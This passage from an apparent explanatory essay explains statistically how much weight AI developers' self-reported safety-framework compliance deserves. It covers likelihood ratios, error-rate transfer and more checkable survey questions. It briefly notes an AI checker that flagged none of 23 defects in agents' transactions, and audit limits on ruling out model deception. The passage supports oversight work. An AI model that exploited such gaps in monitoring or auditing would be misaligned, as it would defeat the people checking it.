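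Automated checks can fail in a similar way. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. It flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction then gives an estimate of zero or less, because it can only adjust the flags that a checker raises. Similarly, a survey in which no developer admitted breaking its safety framework would be little evidence that developers had complied, unless researchers knew that those who break theirs sometimes admit it.

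### What one developer's "fully" is worth

The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates a percentage for a group, but a reader who wants to know about one developer needs a probability. The likelihood ratio measures how much an answer should change that probability. It compares how often an answer comes from firms for which it is true and from firms for which it is false:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

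Suppose that firms which have fully implemented their safety framework answer "fully" 60% of the time and that other firms do so 30% of the time, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that a reader puts the chance of full implementation at 30% before seeing the answer. Of 100 such firms, 30 would have fully implemented their framework, and 18 of those would answer "fully". Of the other 70, 21 would also answer "fully". So 18 of the 39 "fully" answers would be true, and seeing that answer would raise the probability from 30% to about 46%.

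Using odds gives the same result more quickly. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the ratio of 2 gives odds of 0.86, which convert back to a probability of 0.86 / 1.86, or 46%.

These figures are illustrative as well, and the result depends heavily on the starting probability. A reader who began at 10% would end at 18%, and one who began at 60% would end at 75%. Habibzadeh gives the example of a positive blood test for prostate cancer. For an 80-year-old man with an assumed 80% chance of the disease beforehand, the probability rises to about 98%. For a 25-year-old with a 0.5% chance, it stays below 5%.

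Several favourable answers add little more evidence than one if they share the same source. If a company gave three answers, each with a ratio of 2, and their errors were independent, the ratios would multiply to 8 and raise the probability from 30% to 77%. But if one press officer wrote all three from the same document, the probability would stay near the 46% that a single answer gives.

### When careful firms are reluctant to say "fully"

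A firm's claim that it has fully implemented its framework can even be evidence that it hasn't. Imagine 100 firms, some of which check their safeguards carefully and never falsely claim full implementation. The rest don't check, and half of them claim full implementation whether or not it is true.

| Type of firm | Number | Say "fully" if careful firms speak freely | Say "fully" if careful firms are reluctant |
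|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, fully implemented | 24 | 24 | 4 |
| Careless, fully implemented | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful, not fully implemented | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless, not fully implemented | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| All firms | 100 | 57 | 37 |
| Share of "fully" answers that are true | | 47% | 19% |

If careful firms speak freely, an answer of "fully" raises the probability from 30% to 47%. If fear of liability makes them reluctant, only four of the 24 that could truthfully say "fully" might say it, even though their safeguards are the same. The likelihood ratio then falls from 2.1 to 0.54, and an answer of "fully" lowers the probability from 30% to 19%.

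The Australian canteens are a weak real example of a "yes" that is more common where it is false. Principals said that the canteen sold vegetables in 23 of the 26 schools where trainees had seen them (88%) and in 15 of the 16 where trainees had not (94%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.94, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Edwards and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works in such cases, but researchers have to know the error rates to use it. A reader who assumed that "yes" was a good sign would adjust in the wrong direction.

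### Why error rates do not carry over

A measured error rate is most likely to carry over to new cases when the same respondent or checker does the same task on the same kind of material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) nearly meets these conditions. Researchers measured how well GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, using 164 pairs, then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs. They still list the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

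A test's error rates can change considerably in a new setting. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compared hospital patients who clearly had an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another tried the test on the general population, which included more borderline cases, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first study's figures and 50% on the second's.

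A survey about AI policies would have the same problem if researchers validated it only on districts with model policies and districts with none, leaving out the many with a paragraph in an older document. The error rates may also change as policies spread. Habibzadeh reports that across 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, covering 416 studies, specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common.

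Researchers are cautious about moving survey tools even between countries. Dodds and colleagues ran their own validation study in Australian childcare partly because they thought differences in regulation, staffing and culture limited the use of American questionnaires there. Moving a survey tool from school canteens to AI developers is a much bigger step.

A principal who admits to selling sweets risks little, while a developer's answer appears under its name and, in California, a false one could lead to a fine. The threat of a fine might discourage false claims of full implementation, which would raise specificity, but it might also discourage true ones, which would lower sensitivity. Without data on developers, a reader cannot tell which effect is larger.

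There are also too few developers to measure the rates well. Suppose researchers knew that five companies had fully implemented their frameworks, and three of those five answered "fully". The estimated sensitivity would be 60%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

The hardest problem is that there is no agreed way to establish whether a "yes" is true. An observer can see whether a canteen sells chips, but whether a developer has "fully implemented" its framework depends on which safeguards are due and what the text requires. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles disputes over these questions before a model's release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, hold that the top two of their four audit levels, including the only one that could rule out serious deception, are not yet feasible. They add that changes to AI systems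 can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate a test's accuracy by comparing it with an imperfect standard, provided they know the standard's own error rates. In an example from Habibzadeh, a test appears to have a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 77% when compared with another fallible test, but correcting for the second test's errors raises these to 95% and 80%. For reviewers of AI developers, such error rates would be just as hard to measure.

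### Replacing one vague question with five checkable ones

Better questions could make developers' answers more useful without any correction. The Future of Life Institute asks companies to choose a level of implementation for their whole framework. It could instead ask about each safeguard separately, as in this table, which uses invented answers.

| Question | Possible answer | How someone could check it |
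|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard does your framework require? | A filter that blocks help with biological weapons | Find the requirement in the framework |
| Which models does it cover, and on which platforms is it running? | Model A, on the public app but not on contractors' platforms | Send test requests on each platform |
| On what date did it start running, and when did someone last test it? | 3 March; last tested on 12 October | Compare the dates with the model's release |
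| What record shows this? | A test report and the system's logs | Ask to see them |
| Who outside the responsible team has seen the record? | A named auditor, on 20 October | Ask the auditor |

Companies should also be able to answer "not yet due", "due but not running" or "not known". Readers could then tell whether a company had counted safeguards for dangers that its models do not yet pose. Some details would help attackers, so companies might have to show those to a reviewer instead of publishing them.

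Homewood and colleagues show how a compliance reviewer could break down a promise in this way. In their invented example, a company promises to keep its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. They turn this promise into five yes-or-no checks, such as whether two named team members monitor the safety case and whether staff meet to review it after each release. The reviewer would then test a random sample of such checks. The method is expensive, and rigid checks could make it harder for a company to respond to new risks. Staff could also hold every meeting without correcting anything in the safety case.

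Parts of the institute's 2026 survey already ask for details that outsiders could check. When asked about outside testing, OpenAI named the organisations that had tested GPT-5.5 and said what each had examined, so a sceptic could ask them. A question should also specify the model. The survey form listed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in the same answers OpenAI described GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind described Gemini 3.1 Pro.

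Even a detailed question is not enough if respondents don't have to supply evidence. Z.ai ticked all five of the survey's emergency measures, including a full live drill in the past 12 months, but the survey did not require the drill's date, a record of it or the name of an outside witness.

Suppose five checkable questions about a safeguard cut the rate of false claims to 5% of firms without it, while half of the firms that had it running gave complete answers. The likelihood ratio would be 10, so complete answers would raise a 30% starting probability that a firm had the safeguard running to 81%. This result would apply only to that safeguard.

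Five questions about each of 20 safeguards would make a 100-question survey, which few companies would complete. When a company claims that all 20 are running, the institute could instead choose three at random and ask the five questions about only those. If five of the 20 were not running, the three would include at least one of those five about 60% of the time.
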